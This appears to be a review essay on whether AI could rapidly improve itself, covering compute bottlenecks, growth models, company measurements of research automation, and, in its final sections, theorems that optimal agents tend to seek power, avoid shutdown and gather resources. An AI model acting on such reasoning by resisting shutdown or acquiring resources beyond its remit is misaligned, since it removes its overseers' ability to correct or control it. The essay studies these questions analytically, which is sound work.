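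This method works only if each further gain in ability is worth about as much as the last. If later gains are worth less, the method overstates what better researchers would achieve. Later gains could also be worth more, because the first AI cleverer than any person might find many ideas that are easy for it but that nobody before it could have reached. Davidson agrees that this may make the returns larger beyond the human range, and suggests that comparing the best researcher with the tenth best might show whether they are already rising.

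Current estimates vary widely. Davidson assumed in his model that systems trained with ten times the effective compute would do research 4 times faster. When he recalculated this from a survey of researchers at AI companies and Greenblatt's conversion, he got 2.2 times. The figures differ partly because Greenblatt allocates some of each gain to copies and speed, leaving less for ability. Over six tenfold increases in effective compute, the first figure would multiply the pace of research by about 4,000 and the second by about 110.

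### Can researchers replace experiments?

Even excellent researchers may run out of compute to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) ask to what extent additional research labour could make up for a shortage of compute. Better researchers could design experiments more carefully, choose more promising ones and learn more from small ones. But if an idea has to work in a very large model, they may eventually have to test it in one.

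Whitfill and Wu use a standard economic formula in which one input can replace another with a constant degree of ease:

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

- F is the effective amount of research effort.
- K is the compute available for experiments.
- L is research labour, whether human or AI.
- γ (gamma) is the weight given to compute, between 0 and 1.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour and compute replace each other.

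When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a lack of compute. When it is below 1, each input limits what the other can do. At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose γ is 0.5, σ is 0.5, and the company starts with one unit each of labour and compute. The formula simplifies to

F = 1 ÷ (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

which gives 1 at the start. As L grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first stays at 0.5, so F can never exceed 2. An unlimited number of researchers would only double the research effort. Faster thinking has the same limit in a project that spends half its time waiting for experiments.

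The result depends heavily on σ, as the table shows for the same company with its compute held fixed:

| Labour multiplied by | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1 million | Just under 2 times | 1,000 times | About 250,000 times |
| Without limit | 2 times | No limit | No limit |

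Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how much compute and labour OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies respond to such a change by using far more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, which would let labour replace compute fairly easily.

They then tried counting experiments near the size of the companies' largest models, instead of raw compute. Each calculation had become cheaper, but the largest models had grown so much that an experiment near their size had become more expensive. The estimate fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

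The data are too limited to determine which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and many of the wages are estimates. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training, because they had a figure only for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is especially bad for the second estimate, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed. The first estimate uses better data, but if its formula were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer so much.

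A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* raised the same problem for AutomatedCorp. The commenter argued that the bottleneck is the number of large experiments, and doubted that researchers could have developed tool use or reasoning models by experimenting only with systems as small as GPT-2, released in 2019. Greenblatt replied that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments near that size. He estimated that using about a thousand times less compute for the final training run would set it back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which seemed acceptable if its research was fast enough. His answer depends on small experiments still giving useful results.

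Researchers at the companies also expected experiments to be the main limit. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine replacing every employee with 30 AI copies of equal skill, each thinking 30 times faster, so that research labour rose 900-fold. The researchers thought AI progress might speed up 2 to 20 times, but stressed that they were very uncertain.

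Even the highest of these estimates is below the thirtyfold speed of each copy. The interviewees thought small experiments would gain most, because much of the time people spend on them goes into writing code. They disagreed about how much AI could save on large experiments by planning them better. One said that people already choose experiments well and that random variation in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value and that AI might find more of these. The interviewers spoke to only five people, all from their professional networks.

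Compute could also run short for uses other than experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that a company needs compute to run its AI researchers and to train the improved models. If all of this comes from the same chips, running more AI researchers leaves less compute for testing their ideas.

### Agents with money left over

Current AI systems give some indication of whether time and money can make up for weaknesses in research ability. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when the data given to a model has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the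 two papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their initial ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' early approaches, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other abandoned all six of its approaches within fourteen hours, then argued that no such method could work.

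Kirgis and colleagues doubted that more time or money would have changed the main results, and both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Other AI systems repeatedly reviewed the agents' drafts and found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of trying something new. More reasoning did help, since trial runs without it had produced much worse papers.

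When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different ideas, and had little left for properly testing the one it chose. A larger budget might have helped this agent more than the first. It used a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones, but they again judged that it had contributed nothing new.

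Two research questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. The original authors had worked for months and used far more compute. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which may have affected how they designed and interpreted the study. The models are also no longer the newest. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher than Sol on ARC-AGI-3, so it might not fail in the same way.

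It is also unclear how much AI progress requires open-ended research. Agents have beaten human experts at some automatically scored tasks, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. If most progress comes from thousands of improvements like these, a company could achieve a lot with many fast agents of moderate ability. If progress depends on noticing that a whole approach is wrong, such agents would help much less.

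### More code than software

In software development, AI speeds up some steps of the job and people still do the rest. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier who had not.

With the full range of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, developers recorded 180% more commits (saved sets of changes to the code) and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more software. The gap between code written and software released was even larger for agents that work alongside the programmer, with lines of code rising by 741% and releases by 20%.

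Demirer and colleagues explain this by the human work that remains at each later stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25, so each is a poor replacement for the other. At that elasticity, with equal weights and fixed human effort in the formula above, even unlimited AI output at one stage could raise the output of the next by only 26%.

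This finding applies better to companies that still rely on people than to one that has automated everything. If AI could also review and release the code, that bottleneck would disappear, but an AI company would still have to wait for experiments. The study also can't account for every other difference between the developers who adopted the tools and those who did not. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the study gives no separate estimate of how agents that work alone affect releases, because they cannot release software themselves.

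The extra releases may not have been worth much to users. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found that the number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four, and a growing share attracted hardly any users. This may be because the new apps were poor or because people had not found them yet, and the data don't show which.

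## Self-improvement that raises only speed or efficiency

A better chip or training method can speed up the AI systems that are looking for the next improvement. In principle, this feedback loop could keep accelerating even if those systems never became more intelligent.

### Solomonoff's loop

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a simple version. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Because they run on computers, they now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to

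2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

By the end of the fourth year, the researchers would have finished infinitely many doublings and become infinitely fast.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, got the idea from Ray Solomonoff, whose theory of prediction is the basis of Hutter's AIXI. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, made a more complicated calculation that included money. The price of computing power was then halving about every four years. He reasoned that it would halve every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. A fixed sum spent each year on adding artificial scientists would buy more of them every year, because they would keep making computers cheaper.

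The table gives his estimates of how long the community would take to become infinitely large. It compares yearly spending with what machines that could match all human computer scientists would cost at the starting price.

| Yearly spending | Time to infinity |
|---|---|
| 100% of that cost | 4.6 years |
| 10% | 11.1 years |
| 1% | 21.5 years |

Spending a hundred times less delays the infinity by only 17 years, because falling prices soon matter more than the budget. Solomonoff took the infinity to mean that the equations would stop working at some point, probably because computing would not keep getting cheaper so quickly. But he thought the community could very likely grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years.

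### When part of each round stays slow

Ord's simple loop reaches infinity because every part of a round speeds up. Suppose instead that six months of the first two-year round go to work that faster thinking can't speed up, such as building a chip factory. Only the other 18 months halve with each round, so round *n* takes 0.5 + 1.5 ÷ 2^(*n*−1) years.

| Round | If everything speeds up | If six months do not |
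|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 15 months |
| 3 | 6 months | 10.5 months |
| 4 | 3 months | 8.25 months |
| 10 | 34 hours | 6 months and a day |
| First 10 rounds together | just under 4 years | just under 8 years |
| First 20 rounds together | just under 4 years | just under 13 years |

After ten doublings, the researchers think 1,024 times faster than they did at the start, but they finish rounds only about four times as often. From then on, their speed doubles about every six months. This is still fast, but it is ordinary exponential growth, which never reaches infinity.

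How often speed eventually doubles depends only on the part of the loop that can't speed up. If that part took a week instead of six months, speed would eventually double every week, which is more than a quadrillionfold increase in a year. So a fixed delay prevents speed from becoming infinite in a finite time, but the loop can still be fast.

### The growth equation

Recent models of automated research usually ignore the separate rounds and treat improvement as continuous. They often start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

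rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. In models of AI research, it is usually efficiency, meaning how much research work a unit of compute can do.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ (delta) is a constant for how productive researchers are.
- λ is the penalty for parallel work from the imaginary companies above.
- β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

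A company that relies on people can increase L only by hiring. If AI does all the research, L is the company's compute, C, multiplied by how much work each unit does:

L = C × A

Substituting this into the first equation gives

rate of improvement = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If the company's compute stays the same, this simplifies to *k* × A^*r*, where *k* is a constant and *r* = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes two years.

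| *r* | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer than the last | 150 years | never |
| 1 | as long as the last | 20 years | never |
| 1.5 | 29% less time than the last | 6.6 years | 6.8 years |
| 2 | half as long as the last | just under 4 years | 4 years |

Ord's simple loop matches the last row. To get *r* = 2, λ has to be 1 and β has to be 0, which means that researchers never duplicate each other's work and ideas never get harder to find. In general, growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. Past research gives some evidence on whether it is. If efficiency has grown steadily, each doubling of research labour should have produced about λ ÷ β doublings of efficiency, so more than one doubling would suggest that an automated loop would accelerate.

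Ord warns against reading too much into such evidence. In this equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time, but only because the equation uses a power of A. If the rate of improvement were A × log A instead, growth would keep accelerating without ever reaching infinity. This could happen if each researcher became slightly more productive as the community grew. Similarly, if some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and its growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, it would never reach infinity, though it might look as if it were heading there.

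### Generation time

In the growth equation, each improvement helps with the next one immediately, but a real company has to train a new model before the model can do any research. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time, by analogy with populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

The number *k* that Yudkowsky took from Fermi's pile measures how many neutrons each neutron produces, but not how quickly. With *k* at 1.0006, the neutron count takes about 1,156 generations to double. In the pile, the count doubled every two minutes, so a generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average. If each generation had lasted a year, doubling would have taken more than a thousand years at the same *k*.

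Ord proves that a quantity which grows in rounds reaches infinity by some finite date if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

- All the generation times, added together, come to a finite total.
- All the improvements, added together, grow without limit.

Each round adds only a finite amount, so the improvements can pass every finite level by a given date only if infinitely many rounds finish by then. This requires the generation times to have a finite total. In the original loop, they add up to four years, so the improvements pass every finite level within that time. If six months of each round can't shrink, the total is infinite, and only a finite number of rounds can finish by any given date, however large the improvements are.

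Two processes based on Ord's examples show how sharp this condition is. In the first, round *n* takes 1/*n* years and multiplies A by 2^A. These times have no finite total, so A never reaches infinity. In the second, round *n* takes slightly less time, 1/*n*^1.01 years, and adds only 1/*n* to A. Here A reaches infinity after about a century, but rises by only about 69 in the first 50 years. The first process is far more worrying for anyone concerned about losing control of AI, because if A starts at 1, it grows to a number with 620 digits in just over two years.

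Ord similarly thinks that a one-time speed-up in research could be dangerous enough, even without further acceleration. If AI made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could shrink towards zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and finding a better way to train a model takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the instructions and tools around its model in seconds, but he expects those gains to run out quickly unless the model itself improves. So he thinks growth might accelerate as machines replace people, settle at a faster exponential rate, and eventually level off.

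The settled rate also depends on every round bringing the same percentage gain. Suppose each round takes six months, but the first doubles efficiency, the second quadruples it, the third multiplies it by eight, and so on. After ten rounds, efficiency would be 2^55 times higher, compared with 2^10 if every round doubled it. A minimum generation time prevents efficiency from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it doesn't stop growth from accelerating.

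### What an efficiency explosion leaves out

The growth equation describes how much work a fixed amount of compute can do. If the AI researchers start out as good as human ones, the company ends up with vastly more research labour of the same quality. Ord therefore calls this an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a labour explosion. He regards it as a lower bound on what might happen, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

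The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, is a small example of a gain in efficiency alone. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements made the training 33 times faster, an average gain of about 4% each. Since the standard stayed the same, the latest model was no more capable than the first.

But efficiency gains can also raise ability, because a company can use the compute it saves to train a more capable model. Forethought's researchers estimate that software could become about a trillion times more efficient before it reaches physical limits. They think this would produce about four jumps in capability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, provided that extra effective compute keeps improving models as it did in the past.

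Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would give models every ability. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a program can check the answer. On tasks without such a check, models might stop improving however much they train. They might also still lack creativity, or the ability to learn continually or from a few examples.

A measure can even become infinite without much changing. As a system's accuracy on some kind of task approaches 100%, its average time between mistakes goes to infinity. That would be useful, but the system might still be hopeless at everything else.

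Ord's doubts concern present training methods, because AIXI would make good use of infinite computation. Faster researchers might also discover a method that works without automatic checks, and the missing abilities would then follow. But the growth equation includes no assumption about whether they could find such a method.

### Room for more researchers

The equation also assumes that doubling the number of researchers adds the same amount of labour as doubling their speed. In Greenblatt's conversion, most of the new labour comes from additional researchers, who would need useful work to do.

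If λ is above zero, adding enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He argues that no number of added engineers would double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

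Philip Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at once. It depends on the tools for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. For example, an accurate simulation of the factory would let engineers test many changes at the same time. He considers three cases:

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the amount of research labour, it never gets in the way, and the usual equation still works.
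- If it rises more slowly than labour but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may increase the growth rate, but growth won't keep accelerating.

Historical data can't easily show which case applies. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually limited research more than a shortage of work for them to do, so nobody has had much chance to observe the second limit.

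Trammell gives two reasons to expect limits to the gains from parallel work in AI research. Some steps in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work. Copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Solomonoff expected almost the opposite. In an afterthought to his essay, he wrote that two experts are better "in the same head" than in the same room. He thought a machine with *n* times the capacity would be far more than *n* times as productive, because its parts would exchange ideas much better than people do. Trammell agrees that AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and experiment logs and don't need years of training. He expects this to raise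 the ceiling a lot, perhaps all at once, but not to remove it.

Trammell suggests an experiment that might help settle the matter. Researchers would set larger and larger groups of AI agents to work on the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for the same length of time. They could then see at what group size extra agents stop helping, and how much that size grows with better coordination tools. He also notes that making each AI researcher more intelligent would speed up research without adding to their number, so his ceiling mainly limits how far adding researchers can replace ability.

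### Data from outside

Neither extra speed nor extra copies will supply data that nobody has collected. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Sebastian Benthall, then at the University of California, Berkeley, used this to argue against an intelligence explosion. He treated prediction as an essential part of intelligence and identified four ways to improve it:

- A system can calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are perfect.
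- It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start with better assumptions, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without data.
- It can get better data, but only by interacting with the world.

Better hardware raises the second limit but doesn't supply missing data. For example, if a coin comes up heads 60 times in 100 tosses, its true chance of heads is probably within about five percentage points of 60%. A computer a million times faster would give the same estimate. Making the estimate ten times more precise would take about 10,000 tosses.

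But the coin is an easy case, because anyone can get nearly all the information out of 100 tosses. Real systems are far from making perfect use of their data, so they may be able to improve a great deal before they reach Benthall's limits. Forethought's researchers also think AI companies can generate all the data they need to automate their own research. They think chip design is harder to automate, partly because hardware experiments have to happen in the physical world. Benthall's argument therefore seems stronger for systems that need to learn about medicine or politics than for those that only need to write better software.

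Benthall also argued that improvements might get harder to find. If the difficulty rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, the system's effort and the difficulty grow together, and intelligence increases by only the same amount each year. He described none of this as decisive. Historical data can help to answer whether the difficulty rises that fast.

### Three loops and diminishing returns

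In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill estimate the returns for three feedback loops. AI could improve its own software, design better chips, or control robots that build more chip factories. The researchers describe their figures as very rough and ignore obstacles such as regulation and war.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible growth in effective compute |
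|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 100,000-fold on Earth |

They accept that ideas get harder to find, but argue that progress still accelerates if each doubling of effort more than doubles the result. For software, they cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research labour, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. In Benthall's scenario of rising difficulty, the figure would be 0.5, which is well below the best estimate but within the range.

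Even a figure of 1.2 might mean quite mild acceleration. If λ is 0.6, for example, β would be 0.5 and *r* would be 1.1. The tenth doubling of efficiency would then take a little over half as long as the first, compared with about 1/500 as long in Ord's simple loop.

The returns look better for hardware. Historically, doubling all research on chips produced about five doublings of the computing power a dollar buys. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect a lower figure if only the mental work increases, or if chips approach physical limits, but they still think it is probably above one.

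Chip production may not need new ideas. If robots can build everything they need, twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in the robots makes growth faster still. The researchers recognise that raw materials could become scarce, but point out that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

They also argue that one loop could take over when another runs out. For instance, software might improve a thousandfold and then stall, with rapid progress resuming only after years of building factories. Faster software progress might also produce technologies that shorten the delays in the other loops. They put the chance of acceleration at 75% with the software and chip technology loops together, and 90% with all three loops.

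Estimates of how far those delays could shrink are more speculative. Some improvements to a finished model take only a day to make and test, and a fruit-fly population can double within days, which also doubles the number of fruit-fly brains. The researchers conclude from such examples that effective compute might conceivably double every day. But fruit-fly brains can't run arbitrary software, and training a new model still took months when the researchers were writing.

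### What companies have measured

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses a scale that Epoch AI developed and Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from level 0, where AI does none of the work, to level 5, where it does all of it. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August, 26% of the work had reached level 4, compared with less than 1% in February. Over 90% was at level 3 or higher, but none was at level 5.

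Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built this prototype from Slack messages and other internal records. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from July and sorted them into 542 broader and narrower categories. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Having Claude assess its own contribution is an obvious weakness.

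Even accurate ratings would not measure how much faster research had become. If work that once took 26% of the time now took none, and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times faster. The real gain could be larger, since AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, since someone has to check its output. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

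In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that only evidence from inside companies can. Much of that evidence consists of people's own estimates. In a May survey of AI use by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the median participant claimed to work 3 times faster with AI but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR gave tentative reasons to doubt even that increase.

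Surveys of a company's own staff have similar problems. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk from automated research, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it.

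The median OpenAI researcher's spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day by late August, according to OpenAI figures in a chart that Willison (2026) reproduces. This shows that researchers use far more AI, but not how much more research they produce. In the spring, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

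One reason the two can differ is that AI may be taking the easiest gains. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. A robot that can reach only the lower branches will pick those apples quickly and then be of little use until it gets a longer arm. A company that had just bought one might mistake the sudden jump in its harvest for a lasting increase.

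A broader economic study, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doesn't settle the matter either. In a July 2026 note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the study, call its numerical estimates "very loose" and say the least certain part is how much the search for better algorithms speeds up as models become more capable. Shortages of data, compute or experiments could cause an acceleration to fade, but Cunningham and Whitfill found none of the evidence for this overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

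The newest figure is also the least certain. According to the educational website Globaia, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic between August and October 2026, and estimated that progress was about twice as fast as it would otherwise have been. This is a second-hand account, and the figure seems to refer to well-specified tasks. If it is right, AI is already speeding up its own development substantially. But a twofold gain could be a one-off, whereas in Solomonoff's loop the pace increases with each round. Outsiders would need measurements from several successive models, including how long each round took, to tell which is happening. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

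## Why an optimiser would gather resources

In the loops described so far, people at AI companies decide how many chips to buy. An optimiser might also gather resources for itself, whatever its goal. This idea is part of the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that the same means are useful for very different goals.

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", tendencies they would show unless somebody deliberately counteracted them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) developed the idea but thought the word "drive" misleading, because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, without feeling any drive to do so. Bostrom's list of what almost any intelligent agent would find useful includes survival, keeping its present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

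For resources, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. More resources would help an agent to achieve almost any goal.
2. A sufficiently capable agent recognises this.
3. So it will probably try to get more resources.

Bostrom supported the first premise by pointing out that an agent with advanced enough technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything. It could use extra compute to think faster or for longer, and spare matter to build backups and defences. Even an agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips could use more resources to keep checking that it has made exactly 32. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the agent would continue if it had no better use for the resources.

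Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, observes that arguments like this need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If anything that makes success slightly more probable promotes the goal, then recounting the paperclips a thousandth time promotes it, and so does building a factory for better counting machines. If promotion requires more than a minute increase in probability, most of this accumulation has no purpose.

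Gathering resources also takes effort. Bostrom accepted that an agent without easy ways to acquire or use them may do better to leave them alone, and that rivals may already have taken what is available. Gathering them would be easiest for a superintelligence that has no rivals and can build self-copying spacecraft. After one launch, the copies could gradually settle much of the observable universe. His argument is therefore stronger for a system that is already extremely able than for one that might gather resources to make up for a lack of ability.

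The second premise restricts the argument further, because Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He wrote that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise what would help them, so he concentrated on superintelligence. A program that searches for proofs might finish sooner if it had money to rent more computers, but it can't seek that money unless it knows that money exists, that money can rent computers and that there is some way to earn it. The argument therefore applies only to systems that have some understanding of the world.

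### One outcome against three

Anyone trying to prove the thesis has to replace "almost any goal" with something they can count or calculate. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares did this with a model of resources. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025), their model divides the world into separate regions, and an agent decides how to distribute its resources among them. Fixed rules determine how each region changes and how many new resources each allocation produces.

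Suppose an agent cares only about region A, but every unit it spends in region B returns two units in the next round. If it can wait, it will spend in B first. If B returned half a unit, the agent would spend nothing there. These conclusions depend on the rules, and Tarsney thinks such specific assumptions give limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

The best-known theorems, from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), are more abstract. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in machine learning. In each of a finite number of states, the agent chooses an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state. A reward function gives every state a number, and a policy specifies what the agent does in each state. A policy is optimal if no other policy would collect more reward.

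Suppose an agent must choose between two paths. The left path leads to a single final outcome, A. The right path leads to a junction where the agent can choose between three final outcomes, B, C and D. If the value of each outcome is drawn independently at random from the same distribution, with no ties, each of the four is equally likely to be the best. Three of the four are on the right, so the right path is the better choice for three quarters of possible agents, and we can work this out without knowing any agent's goal.

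The result doesn't depend on which distribution the values come from. Any four different values, such as 1, 5, 6 and 90, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The highest value goes to A in 6 of these and to B, C or D in the other 18. Turner and colleagues define "most" in much this way, by counting the rearrangements of a reward function. In general, if one path leads to a single outcome and the other to a choice of *n*, the second path is best with probability *n* ÷ (*n* + 1), which is 90% for nine outcomes and 99% for ninety-nine.

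The bias disappears if the agent cares only about its next step. It then compares the first place on the left with the first place on the right, and each is better half the time. Turner and colleagues observe the same thing in an example of their own. So the bias appears only if the agent cares about what lies beyond the junction and knows what is there.

They also define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there:

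POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × the average of [V(*s*) − R(*s*)]

- *s* is the agent's present state.
- γ (gamma) is the discount rate, between 0 and 1, which sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later.
- V(*s*) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy would collect from *s* onwards.
- R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* already, which the agent can no longer affect.
- The average covers all the reward functions the agent might have, according to their probability.

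If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the end of the left path has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. The junction on the right has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. This POWER of 3/4 would change with the distribution, but the three-in-four chance would not.

At a fork like this, the option with more POWER is usually better, but not always. Suppose a short road leads to two restaurants, and a long road leads to the same two and a third. By the same measure, the long road has a POWER of 3/4 and the short one 2/3. But anyone who dislikes a detour should take the long road only if the third restaurant is the best of the three, which happens one time in three. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has an example with the same figures.

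The theorems apply most directly to shutdown, which models often represent as a single state that the agent can never leave, like outcome A. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who dies is stuck at "game over", while one who stays alive can still reach thousands of other situations. Turner and colleagues prove that, for an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited time, most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, including reward functions unrelated to Pac-Man's usual score. They conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents when the distant future counts almost as much as the present.

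An optimal policy is the best possible behaviour in a model, which may be far from what a limited agent will find or what training will produce. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments and that real agents usually see only part of their situation, but they still expected the main conclusions to carry over. According to *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026), later theorems cover wider classes of decision-maker and trained agents whose behaviour is not optimal, though under simplifying assumptions. The same paper suggests that an agent seeking power need not fight for control of the Earth, because if it could eventually support itself in space, cooperating with people might be the fastest way to get there.

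### Having resources and pursuing them

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that resources would often be useful, but denies that agents will therefore try to get them. He remarks that being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, yet he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take time that he values more than the money and he would probably fail. Similarly, an AI that only wants to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources or improve its own mind first, because that would delay the milk.

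Some defenders of the thesis have told him that a superintelligence could acquire resources at much lower cost. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this claim assumes something about the agent's desires. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal, doesn't support such an assumption. This reply seems only partly right, because the length of a delay depends on the agent's abilities, even if how much the delay matters depends on its desires. If the milk-fetching AI could double its resources in a millisecond, it would lose almost nothing by doing so.

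Gallow then asks what an agent would do if its desires were a random sample from all possible desires, with no built-in preference for any outcome. If it makes only one decision, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of two options. In the earlier example, the right path was better three times in four because the agent could choose between B, C and D at the junction. If a lottery picked one of them with equal probability instead, the agent would have to compare A with the average of the other three. A would then be better half the time, provided the distribution of values is symmetrical, as Gallow assumes.

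If there are more than two options, some are more likely than others to be the best one. Gallow finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance. The value of a lottery is an average of several outcomes, so it is usually middling. A certain outcome is more often very bad, but also more often very good, which makes it more likely to beat all the other options. But these biases can be small. In one example, the agent chooses between three options with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow also proves that an agent with three options will choose each one at least 25% of the time if the options have different possible outcomes.

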